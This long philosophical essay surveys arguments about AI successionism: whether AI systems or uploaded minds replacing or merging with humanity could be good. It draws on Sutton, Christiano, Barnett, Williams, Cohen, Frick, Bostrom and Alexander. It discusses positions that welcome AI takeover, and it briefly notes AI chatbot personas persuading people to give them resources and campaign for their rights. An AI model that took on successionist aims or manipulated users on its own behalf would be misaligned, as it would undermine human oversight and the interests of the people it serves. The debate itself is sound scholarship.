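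Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training software by rewarding it for success), makes the same comparison. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* includes remarks he made after winning the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in March 2025. He asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When he was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by saying that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". The remarks come from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price. Landymore credits Price with coining the label "cheerful apocalyptics" in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

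In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. Humanity has no single authority or shared view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AIs or to AI-augmented humans. Even if every step of the argument is correct, it shows only that succession will happen. Ageing has been inevitable so far, but that doesn't make it good. If succession is coming, we have more reason to care about what the successors are like.

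Sutton is right that DNA isn't sacred, but people can object to being killed by an AI because they and their children want to go on living. His family comparison also partly undermines his case, since parents who hope their children will outdo them would still usually object to being killed by them. In *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Sutton says that biological extinction is "not the point", because our understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, replies in the same article that people who think this way are "playing dice".

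In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher gives a different reason to want such descendants: they could make our own lives more meaningful. Part of his case is that human-like lives would continue after we die, which would give us a reason to create successors who are like us in some ways, but not just any powerful machine. Sauchelli suggests that some AIs might count as "some of us", in which case a future where only they survived might not be our extinction.

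### The Worthy Successor symposium

These ideas have supporters in the AI industry. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Sigal Samuel, a journalist who attended, described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence US AI policy.

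Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have kinds of experience humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

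The guests wanted different futures. Some hoped to enhance humans or upload their minds. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said he would accept human extinction because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

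The researcher's reason is poor. A library also preserves human writing, and a world containing only a library would have no value on the impartial view, because nothing in it would be conscious. Faggella's reason is better because he thinks consciousness is what is worth preserving, but he still has to show that an AI could be conscious. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as a successionist who explicitly opposes tormenting and destroying humans, but adds that his position still allows digital species to replace us.

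It's hard to tell how common these views are. The organiser chose the guests, and some of them may have come out of curiosity. Torres (2026) objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term hides a larger group who want transformed versions of themselves to take over from our species as posthumans. Members of that group can reject replacement by AI and still favour a future with no biological humans. Under the impartial argument, either future would be acceptable as long as the lives in it went well.

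### Which successors deserve control

Paul Christiano asked which AIs would make good successors in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He uses "aligned" narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operators want, so an unaligned AI could still have good aims. Knowing how to build one that does would give people a fallback if alignment proved too difficult.

He considers two ways in which handing over to such an AI could lead to a good future. The direct way is that it does things with its power that we would judge to be good. The indirect way is stranger, and he illustrates it with a plan that he calls implausible:

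1. Build a computer simulation of Earth and run it until evolution produces a civilisation.
2. Shortly before that civilisation reaches our own level of maturity, check what its members are like.
3. If they are decent, show them the real world and hand it over to them.

Non-human successors running on computers might think a thousand times faster than we do and survive ecological disasters that would kill us. They needn't share our tastes to count as a good outcome. The argument for handing them control is a version of the golden rule. Many civilisations might face the same choice, and any of them might turn out to be the simulated one. If decent civilisations are willing to hand control to each other, they will control more of the universe overall, and some of them will have values like ours.

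Picking the right civilisation would be crucial. A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that a civilisation that would hand over to anybody is a bad choice, because passing control to it is like passing control to a random civilisation. We would have to predict whether the simulated people would themselves choose carefully, and we have a poor understanding of how alien societies develop. The indirect way also relies on disputed theories about how to make decisions when others are reasoning about the same choice. The direct way is simpler, and most successionists seem to have it in mind.

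Christiano also warns against being happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thinks people who feel this way are comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe, maximising some machine equivalent of profit.

An AI's suffering could matter a great deal without giving the AI any claim to run the world, just as it's wrong to hurt a toddler even though a toddler couldn't run a hospital. It's also easy to make people sympathize with an AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) notes that some ChatGPT 4o personas have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. This is evidence that the personas are persuasive, but not that they feel anything or would govern well.

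A successor's values don't have to match ours closely for us to call it good. A man who hates opera can still be glad that other people enjoy it, and he could feel the same about strange pleasures in a civilisation of machines. One reader suspected that Christiano's question answers itself, because an unaligned AI is valuable only if its values match ours, which sounds like alignment. That's partly right, since calling a successor good requires some standard, and a civilisation devoted to maximising its own suffering would fail almost everyone's.

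### Barnett on unaligned AI

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that total utilitarians have little reason to prefer aligned AIs to unaligned ones. Utilitarians care about whether minds have good experiences or get what they want, and unaligned AIs might do both. Making AIs share human preferences changes which preferences get satisfied, but it doesn't obviously increase total welfare.

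Alignment could still matter to a total utilitarian if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings, but Barnett doubts both.

He argues that a mind with an odd goal could still be conscious. The standard example of a misaligned AI is one that turns everything into paperclips, but a civilisation of paperclip makers could enjoy making them, just as people enjoy owning luxury watches. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, he notes, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, it may arise fairly easily in complex minds. He adds that developers will probably train both aligned and unaligned AIs on human data, so the unaligned ones might not be especially alien.

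He points out that very few humans are total utilitarians about creating other conscious beings. People deliberately bring vast numbers of animals into existence, but mostly to eat them. Many would protect a wilderness from development even if the land could hold data centres full of happy minds. He expects a human-controlled future to spend its wealth mainly on existing people and their families. Whether the AIs that serve them are conscious would then depend mostly on whether conscious AIs are cheaper to run, and much the same would be true in an unaligned future.

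The most serious problem is that a small share of resources could produce most of the value. Suppose people in a human-controlled future spend 1% of their resources on creating good lives for their own sake, and this produces 1,000 times as much welfare per unit of resources as arises by accident. If an AI civilisation in which nobody aims at welfare scores 1, the human future scores about 11, and 10 of those points come from the 1%. These numbers are invented, but Christiano made a similar point in the discussion of his essay. He thought an AI's preferences matter far more than its own experience, and that we shouldn't expect much value to appear as a side effect of goals we don't care about.

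Barnett can reply that AIs trained on human writing might also pick up some concern for welfare. If they spent half a per cent of their resources on it, their future would score about 6. The disagreement then depends on what share of their resources humans and AIs would each devote to welfare, and nobody has good evidence about either. The lack of evidence supports Barnett's claim that the value of alignment is very uncertain on this view, but not his tentative suggestion that it is roughly neutral.

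A critic later complained that Barnett kept moving between different claims, including that human extinction might be fine if it led to more welfare and that harm to human-like AIs should matter as much as harm to humans. The second claim is milder and doesn't imply the first. Barnett doesn't treat total utilitarianism as the whole of morality. He thinks AI killing everyone would be very bad, mainly because of the deaths, but not far worse than billions of people dying of old age over several decades. He suspects that people who claim to be impartial and still reject his conclusion are giving humanity special weight.

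### Whether successors would feel anything

The case so far depends on successors being conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society of economic and technological marvels with nobody conscious to benefit from them, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Such a world would have no value under the impartial argument, however clever its inhabitants were.

Some philosophers think that knowledge, achievement or getting what you want can be good for you even if you never feel anything. Erler takes this possibility seriously. If what makes you the same person is an overlapping chain of memories and intentions, and a system could have these without feeling anything, then you might survive as an unconscious machine and still achieve things. But he doubts that the achievements would be worth much. He asks who would choose extra years as a kind of sleepwalker, even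 one who was brilliant at chess or finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also imagines a world of systems like DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, all advancing their fields with no conscious observer. He thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if we could assume they were conscious.

Serious doubt about whether successors would be conscious can outweigh the promise of better lives. Suppose a successor civilisation would be twice as good as a human one if its members were conscious, and worthless if they weren't. With a 40% chance that they are conscious, its expected value is only 80% of the human one's.

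Successors could also be conscious and miserable. One reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and that a powerful AI might find pain an efficient way to control its workers. If the AI didn't care about suffering, it might create enormous numbers of workers who suffered. That future would be worse than an unconscious one, so consciousness alone wouldn't be enough to make the successors' future good.

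We can't yet tell from research which of these futures to expect. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories of consciousness, compared two leading theories by recording the brain activity of 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, challenged important predictions of both. The theories also have different implications for machines. Under global workspace theory, a system is conscious if it makes information widely available to its different parts, which a computer could do. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and an ordinary computer would have almost none whatever program it ran.

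Other researchers study AI systems directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the activity pattern for a particular concept into a model while it was working and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. That suggests some limited ability to monitor its own processing, but a system could monitor itself without feeling anything.

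What AI systems say about themselves isn't much help either, because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Barnett takes training on human data as a reason to expect AIs to resemble us, but the same training makes their testimony less reliable. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who suggested in September 2026 that AI might carry on human culture after our extinction, asked how we could know whether AI had become conscious (quoted by Thu Vân in *AI may one day carry torch of human culture, says Richard Dawkins*). A civilisation that handed over to AI before anyone could answer that question might never find out that it had made a mistake.

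### Why the idea appeals

Kulveit thinks successionism spreads for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. He starts with the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict. A builder of advanced AI may think of himself as a good person and also know the arguments that his work could end in disaster. Other people may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, or struggle to reconcile their fear of AI with a lifelong belief that technology makes things better. Believing that replacement is noble or inevitable makes all of this easier to bear, and lets the builder see himself as a hero. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve such tension to spread, and he thinks successionism will draw on familiar ideas, such as opposition to prejudice and the image of AIs as our children.

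This is plausible for some people. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a major AI company who expected AI to rule humanity permanently and said he couldn't see any other option. But he also said it wasn't the outcome he preferred, only much better than everybody dying. He may have been comforting himself or just ranking two bad outcomes, and we can't tell which from his remarks alone.

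Successionism could be true even if Kulveit is right about why people believe it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment on Kulveit's essay that it's bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that one could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI risk. Kulveit's account is most useful to people who already find successionism attractive, because it gives them a reason to check whether they would accept the arguments if the conclusion were less comforting.

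Kulveit also objects to the successionists' reasoning. He says they often defend the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then go on as if they had shown that the kinds likely to happen if nobody prevents them would be good. Shiller's argument supports only the weaker claim, because he assumes that builders can choose every trait of the minds they make. Someone who expects real builders to have much less control could accept his argument and still count most AI takeovers as doom.

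## The case for valuing humanity in particular

Barnett suspected that people who call themselves impartial and still reject his conclusion are giving humanity special weight. Some philosophers openly argue that we should. They take a partial view, on which people may rightly care more about humanity because it is theirs, or about what already exists because it exists. A father who rescues his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's doesn't have to believe that her life is objectively worth more.

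Four arguments of this kind apply to the 2150 world. Depending on which one someone accepts, they could welcome merger or consider it a disaster.

### Loyalty to one's own species

*The Human Prejudice*, by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, is the best-known defence of loyalty to humanity. The essay came out in 2006, after his death, but the Daily Princetonian had reported on a lecture version in *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002).

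Williams denies that humans matter to the universe, but he also denies that this makes human life insignificant. If the universe has no point of view, we can't be insignificant from its point of view either. He argues that things matter from somebody's point of view, and that human beings matter a great deal from ours.

Critics call this attitude speciesism, by analogy with racism. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher most closely associated with the charge, thinks that killing a human is usually worse than killing another animal because of features such as self-awareness and rationality. He would judge each individual by those features, because he thinks being human is no better a reason for favoring someone than being white.

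Williams replies that the two reasons work differently. When racists have to justify themselves, they usually claim that another race is less intelligent or less moral, and the claim is false. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone. Williams also thinks that the features Singer values have no firmer foundation than humanity does. If self-awareness matters because we value it, then humanity matters for the same reason. If the universe is simply better for containing self-awareness, we have gone back to the idea that things have value independently of us.

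This gives the two values equal standing, but it doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict. Someone who cares about both humanity and consciousness would still have to choose if successors offered far more conscious life than humans could.

Williams's attack on impartiality is less convincing. Utilitarians often appeal to an imaginary observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams says this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who felt it would want to destroy the planet. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer's complaint that a sensible observer would count happiness as well. Grau replies that pleasure would hardly console anyone who felt that much pain. Grau may be right about how the observer would feel, but that is a poor guide to whether the world is worth having. Surgery is worth doing even though a surgeon who felt every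 patient's pain couldn't operate.

Loyalty to a group also needs limits, since a racist can say "he's one of us" too. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, asks which group loyalties are acceptable and why loyalty to humanity should need no justification. Williams acknowledges the lies and violence that often go with group loyalty. A reasonable limit is the one we apply to families, where parents may spend their money on their own children but may not steal from other people's children. Under that limit, humans could prefer a human future but would have no right to mistreat conscious machines.

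One difference Williams finds between racism and loyalty to humanity is that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals will never ask us to justify how we treat them. This difference might not last, because artificial minds could ask us for that justification.

Williams imagines aliens coming to Earth. If they came to destroy us, we would defend ourselves, and he finds that case easy. The harder case is aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they would painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some humans would want to cooperate, and others would organise under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to a loyalty we already have. He warns that people who cooperate on principle might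 have no answer if the aliens concluded, fairly and with regret, that things would go better without us.

Loyalty therefore gives humans a reason to resist outright replacement, even by minds with better lives. It also gives them some reason to resist a slow change in which competent machines remove whatever makes human life distinctive.

What this view implies about merger depends on who counts as one of us. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, one of Williams's critics, imagines discovering that half the people around us have always been made of silicon. He thinks we wouldn't much mind, and infers that species doesn't matter. Grau answers that the silicon people would still be human in the everyday sense, which has little to do with genes. He adds that *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) also takes Williams to mean more than a biological category by "human".

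If Grau is right, Dave is still one of us even when his whole brain is silicon, because he has the same friends, habits and place in his family. Loyalty to humanity would then extend to him. A mind that engineers designed from scratch would have a much weaker claim to that loyalty, at least until it had lived among people for a long time.

Experiments suggest that people care about whether a being is human as well as what it can do. In 2018 the psychologist Lucius Caviola described work in which people favoured a severely disabled human over a chimpanzee they believed was more capable. That fits Williams's account of how we think, but it leaves open whether they would treat an upload as a fellow human or as a capable non-human.

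### A version with cosmic backing

Religious writers often argue that humans have the cosmic importance that Williams thought unnecessary. The International Theological Commission, a body of Catholic theologians that advises the Vatican, published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* in 2026 with Pope Leo XIV's approval. The document bases human dignity on a gift from God. On this view, nobody earns or builds their dignity, so presumably nobody could increase it by adding memory or processing speed.

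The document distinguishes transhumanism, which aims to overcome ageing and even death through technology, from posthumanism, the view that there is no human form worth preserving. It treats transhumanism as "both naive and arrogant" and posthumanism as a kind of escapism that devalues the human. It also rejects "any form of substitution or suppression of the human" as a solution to the tension between our limits and our longing to go beyond them.

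This is a firmer rejection of replacement than Williams's, because it would hold even if everyone stopped feeling loyal to the species. But the Commission also tells readers not to resign themselves to every human limitation, and wants theology to take in whatever is good in scientific progress. On these terms, an implant that lets a paralysed man use a computer seems easy to accept, while uploading to escape death does not. The argument depends on a belief in God that many readers don't share, and believers could disagree about whether an upload would have received the same gift.

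### Keeping what already exists

In "Rescuing Conservatism", the Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we should be biased toward keeping valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. He thought that if we care only about the amount of value in a thing, and so would swap it whenever we could get more, we fail to value the thing itself.

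*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material, and later realised he could destroy it and use the material to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. Cohen would keep *David* because of what he calls particular value, the value a good thing has as the very thing it is. He also describes personal value, which comes from a thing's relation to someone, as with a bride's old wedding dress.

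Both kinds apply to human beings. They are valuable creatures that already exist, and, as Cohen adds, "they are us". He wouldn't even want genetic engineers to remove envy from human nature, partly because our faults are part of what we cherish. He also imagines a man replacing his own defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and calls this "a ghastly scenario".

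This argument is attractive partly because it doesn't require human nature to be the best possible nature, or one that God or evolution intended. If our nature had turned out very differently, Cohen could have defended that one instead.

Pugh and colleagues think Cohen's argument counts against much less than it seems to. Cohen accepts that a large enough gain can outweigh his bias, though we should still regret what we lose, and he thinks justice always outweighs that bias. If bad luck in the genetic lottery is unjust, his own egalitarianism might support some enhancements.

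They also point out that some enhancements preserve what exists. Ageing takes away people's hearing, memory and strength, so a drug that stopped it would preserve a valuable person, much as new stone preserves an old building. A husband whose envy is ruining his marriage might take a drug to reduce the envy and save the marriage, which he values more.

Cohen's favourite example also makes slow change look acceptable. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain what it is, but not exactly as it is. The college has acquired plumbing and electricity over the centuries and is still All Souls, although a glass tower in the main quadrangle would spoil it. Humans have also changed in ways that few people regret. Average scores on intelligence tests rose over several generations, and Pugh and colleagues cite evidence that violence has declined.

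Cohen's bias therefore counts most heavily against outright replacement, which resembles smashing *David* to make *Eve*. Even then, whether it rules out replacement depends on how strong it is. If it doubles the weight of whatever already exists, a successor civilisation 20% better than ours wouldn't justify replacing us, but one three times as good would. Cohen gives no figure, and a total utilitarian who expects successors to create a thousand times as much welfare could accept a very large bias and still favour them.

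It is also unclear what Shiller's plan for a peaceful replacement would destroy. Every human alive today would live out a natural life, and only the human line would end. Pugh and colleagues note the related problem that people who don't exist yet can't have the value of existing things. Cohen's argument applies to future people only if humanity is itself an existing thing that can be lost, distinct from its members at any moment.

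The same three philosophers later tried to fill this gap by combining Cohen's and Williams's ideas. *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* adds a reasonable partiality for humanity to Cohen's bias. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) compare this partiality to the kind that common sense allows toward family, friends or country. On this view, we would have a reason to keep human nature because it is ours, whether or not it is especially good.

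### Why humanity's survival might matter

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2020), then a philosopher at Princeton, compares two reasons for preventing extinction. One is that we should increase the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is worth valuing for itself and not only for what it produces.

Many people find the first reason hard to accept. They think that making existing people happy is good, but that creating more happy people is neither good nor bad. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. If it is correct, the lives that extinction prevents can't explain why extinction would be terrible. John Broome, an economist and philosopher, objects that neutrality would be "greedy", because it could cancel out real harms. A policy might hurt existing people and also lead to the birth of more happy ones, and the neutral births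 would stop us from saying that the policy made things worse overall. Frick discusses this objection at length, so he can't simply take neutrality for granted.

Final value calls for a different response from happiness. Someone who values the Welsh language wants people to keep speaking it, and may want its literature to flourish, but she needn't want as many Welsh speakers as possible. Similarly, Frick's reason supports keeping humanity going but doesn't support filling the galaxy with people. Ten million billion happy successors wouldn't by themselves make up for losing humanity.

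It is much less clear whether a merged population would count as humanity. *'Humanity'*, a paper on what the word refers to, notes that Frick leaves open what would count as humanity surviving. It also suggests that people think of humanity almost as a corporate body, separate from the individuals in it.

Merger and slow change are like Latin's gradual development into Italian, French and Spanish, while a handover to artificial minds is more like Cornwall's people giving up Cornish for English, which was not descended from it. People call Latin a dead language, even though parents and children never stopped understanding each other as it changed. Somebody who values humanity as a living tradition could be satisfied with descendants who differ from us as Italian differs from Latin, but somebody who values *Homo sapiens* as it is now could not.

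Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, reaches a similar concern by a different argument. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He also considers a world like the one in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where people have become infertile but nobody dies early. He thinks many activities would seem pointless in either case. A researcher might give up on a cure for cancer that will take fifty years, and people might lose interest in writing books, reforming institutions or carrying on traditions. If so, much of the meaning in our own lives depends on the survival of people we will never meet.

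A merged lineage could satisfy Scheffler's reasons fairly well if its members carried on what people now care about. They might not need a cure for cancer, but only because they had solved the problem another way. They could still prove theorems, play Bach and argue about justice. Artificial minds that weren't descended from anyone could also do these things, which is close to Danaher's reason for wanting artificial offspring. By this standard, being replaced by machines that loved our music might be better than being succeeded by biological descendants who had forgotten it.

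Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), adds that we have reasons of love, because we care about humanity and not only our projects. Even if machines carried on those projects, the humanity we love might no longer exist.

Most people don't seem to think about extinction this way, at least at first. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. People thought extinction was the worst, but most said the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead was bigger than the step from 80% dead to extinction. They were apparently thinking more about the immediate deaths than about the lost future.

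More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilised its victims instead of killing them, or when the researchers told participants that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. So ordinary people seem to care whether humanity continues, and to notice this concern more when they don't have deaths to think about. None of the three outcomes included successors, so we can't infer from the results whether people would accept a thriving population of uploads as a continuation of humanity.

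### What radical enhancement costs the person

The philosopher Nicholas Agar is less concerned with the species than with the people who would change. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he argues against radical enhancement, which he defines as raising important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He thinks values are partly relative to species. Experiences that are properly valuable to humans might be worth little to posthumans, and vice versa, so people who radically enhance themselves could lose touch with what makes their present lives good.

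Running shows how radical enhancement differs from moderate enhancement. A woman who cuts her marathon time from four hours to three can still enjoy training, racing against friends and finishing. If new legs let her cover the distance in five minutes, she could use running as transport, but it would probably no longer be a sport for her.

The effect on relationships could be worse. Suppose a mother merges with a machine and thinks a thousand times faster than her unenhanced daughter. If the daughter takes ten seconds to answer a question, the mother waits for what feels to her like almost three hours. She could slow herself down for the conversation, but that would be a concession, and she might come to find it a chore.

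According to *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Agar separates this worry from whether the enhanced person is still the same individual. His "evaluative approach" focuses on what makes our continued existence "meaningful or valuable". The mother could survive according to every theory of identity and still have lost most of what she wanted to survive for.

Agar's argument is persuasive against sudden increases in mental ability. It is much weaker against longer lives, since a woman of 150 with a healthy body and an ordinary human mind could go on loving the same people and doing the same work. It is also hard to apply to gradual increases in ability. If each generation improves an ability by only 10%, every improvement looks moderate, but after 50 generations the ability is about 117 times what it was. The people in each generation would grow up with friends like themselves and pursue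 goals that suited their abilities. Nobody would suffer the loss that Agar describes, although the last generation might find our lives dull, and we would find theirs baffling.

Agar's reasons therefore apply mainly to people who merge quickly within one lifetime. Someone who never merges, and lives well while artificial minds gradually take over, could keep all her human pleasures. Williams's and Frick's arguments would apply more to her case than Agar's do.

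### Checking for status quo bias

Any argument for keeping humans as they are may merely reflect a preference for what we are used to. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a large chocolate bar, then let them swap. About nine in ten kept what they had, though the two groups presumably began with similar tastes.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad and that reducing it would also be bad, she believes that the present amount is at least roughly the best one. That could be true, but she should be able to give a reason. If she can't, we should suspect this bias.

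If someone thinks it would be bad for machines to do more of our thinking than they do today, we can ask whether she thinks it would be good for them to do less. That could mean giving up search engines, satellite navigation, machine translation and the software that helps doctors read scans. If she would be glad to lose them, her view is consistent. Most people would probably keep at least some of them, and they then have to explain why the best amount of machine thinking happens to be this year's amount, when the amount ten years ago was very different.

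She could give several good answers. Change has drawbacks of its own, and putting down a phone is easier than undoing the replacement of a hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form memories. She might also say that machines should advise while people decide, and that this arrangement is close to ending. That would be a reason to be wary of going further that doesn't depend on what she is used to. It would also let her accept much more machine thinking, as long as it was advisory.

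Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test, which we can adapt to implants. Suppose a new disease slowly damages everybody's memory, and doctors fit everyone with a chip that exactly makes up for the loss. Years later the disease disappears and people's memories recover, so that with the chip they remember far more than anyone does today. If it seems better to leave the chips in than to remove them, the high level of memory can't be what is wrong with memory chips. Someone who still objects to giving them to healthy people today needs another reason, such as the surgery or the risk.

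Cohen can answer both versions because he openly says that existing things deserve a bias in their favour. But although this bias counts against turning humans into uploads in 2026, it would count against turning the uploads back by 2150, when they would exist and have a history and a culture. The bias gives people today a reason to resist the change, but it is not evidence that the world of 2150 would be worse than ours.

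### The alien fleet

The writer Scott Alexander suggests that much of our resistance to replacement has little to do with species. His *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) starts with a reported quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, when the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander can imagine futures in which he would side with Page and others in which he would side with Musk. In a hopeful one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art that we couldn't understand and remember humans fondly, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out. In a bleak one, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

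He would be more willing to accept successors that were conscious, were clearly separate individuals and cared about things like art and philosophy. Even if they met all these conditions, something would still bother him, and he uses an example to find out what.

Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to Earth and learn from its messages that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He asks whether we should defeat them if a clever trick would let us, and he bets that even Page would side with the humans. He doesn't think this is prejudice, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to want to stop English colonists from wiping them out. The aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property, and he thinks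 their willingness to do so shows that they are less superior than they believe.

We can test his explanation by swapping the roles. Suppose a human fleet sets out to exterminate a peaceful alien species and take its planet. If loyalty to humanity were all that mattered, we should hope the humans win. Most people would surely hope they fail, which suggests that rights explain more of our reaction to the original story than species does. Loyalty can still matter when nobody's rights are at stake, for example in deciding whether to spend money to help humanity continue.

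Violent replacement would clearly violate people's rights, and even someone as impartial as Shiller could accept that objection. Rights are much less help in judging Alexander's hopeful future, in which humans might die out because they preferred robots to each other. No one would have wronged them, but Frick could still say that something of great value had ended. A merger that everyone freely chose would violate no rights either, though it is harder to judge one that people joined because they couldn't earn a living otherwise.

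Alexander also doubts that merger would keep humans in control. He points out that surgeons could already implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. Merging with an AI would mean rewiring so much of your brain that it might no longer be yours. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects the same to happen in other fields before merger is possible, so people who merged would still be far behind the AIs, though slightly less far than everyone else. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may be a poor guide to politics or family life, where people might want a human to decide even if a machine would decide better.

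An unmodified minority in 2150 would be a difficult case for an account based on rights. Suppose nobody has killed them, locked them up or taken their homes. They may even have a vote. But faster minds settle every question before they have understood it. Being outvoted does not violate a citizen's rights, but the right to take part is worth very little to people who can never do so in time.

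## How a gradual transition can lose what people value

The uploads in the story of 2150 remember their childhoods and care about their friends only because the story was written that way. Minds that came out of a real century of change would have whatever traits that process had favoured, which might not be the ones that make a life worth living.

Even someone who accepts uploads as people and feels no special loyalty to *Homo sapiens* has a reason to care how the transition happens. If competition decides which minds get copied and which institutions grow, both could get better at competing while losing most of what anyone wanted from them. This could happen without a war, even if everyone agreed to each step.

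### Bostrom on uploads that compete

Bostrom worked out this possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). His target was the cheerful assumption that evolution tends to produce higher and better forms of life. The first of his two scenarios starts once uploading is possible, and goes roughly like this:

1. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. A new copy needs only computing power, so a successful upload can multiply much faster than any family.
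2. Engineers learn to split a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic or one for language, and to connect modules that came from different people.
3. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so most modules come to follow it.
4. An upload finds it cheaper to hire an expert language module than to maintain her own way with words. Later she hires a module that studies her goals and makes her decisions for her.
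5. A few uploads insist on doing their own thinking, much as some people grow their own vegetables. They are less efficient, and over time they lose out.
6. What remains is a network of specialised modules trading with each other. It may be far more intelligent than any human, but possibly nobody in it is conscious.

The last step could be wrong, since the modules or the whole network might be conscious. But the upload in step 4 has no reason to find out, because she is comparing prices and each purchase makes sense to her.

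In the second scenario, consciousness survives but enjoyment disappears. People value jokes, dancing, love and conversation for their own sake, but all of these take time away from work. If the most productive workers are those who do dull, repetitive work all day and want nothing else, competition will fill the world with workers like that.

Small differences in productivity would be enough. Suppose two groups of uploads start with equal numbers. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a tenth of its gains on music and friends, so it grows by 9%. After 100 years the second group makes up about 29% of the population, and after 500 years about 1%. Its numbers are still growing, and Bostrom notes that losing one's share is different from dying out. The second group could flourish as long as there was room to expand. After that, it would need the other 99% to respect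 its property.

Humour and art may have evolved because they were useful, but Bostrom considers how they could stop being useful. Some of these traits may have spread because they are hard-to-fake displays of ability, as a good joke is a sign of a quick mind. Uploads that could inspect each other's abilities directly wouldn't need the jokes. Other valued traits might stay useful, such as curiosity in a scientist or honesty in a trader. But it would be quite a coincidence if the traits that stayed useful were the same ones that people care about.

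Nothing like this has happened yet, partly because biological evolution is slow. Donating sperm would be an easy way for men to spread their genes, but most don't try to, because human desires evolved in a world without sperm banks. If minds could copy themselves, selection could very quickly favor the desires that lead to the most copies.

No single person or country could prevent this by abstaining, because those who abstain lose. Bostrom concludes that under some conditions the only remedy is a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making body at the top. It could tax joyless growth and subsidise the kinds of life that people value. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, and a permanent dictatorship would also be a bad outcome. Bostrom presents both scenarios as possibilities and doesn't say how likely they are.

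### Institutions that stop needing people

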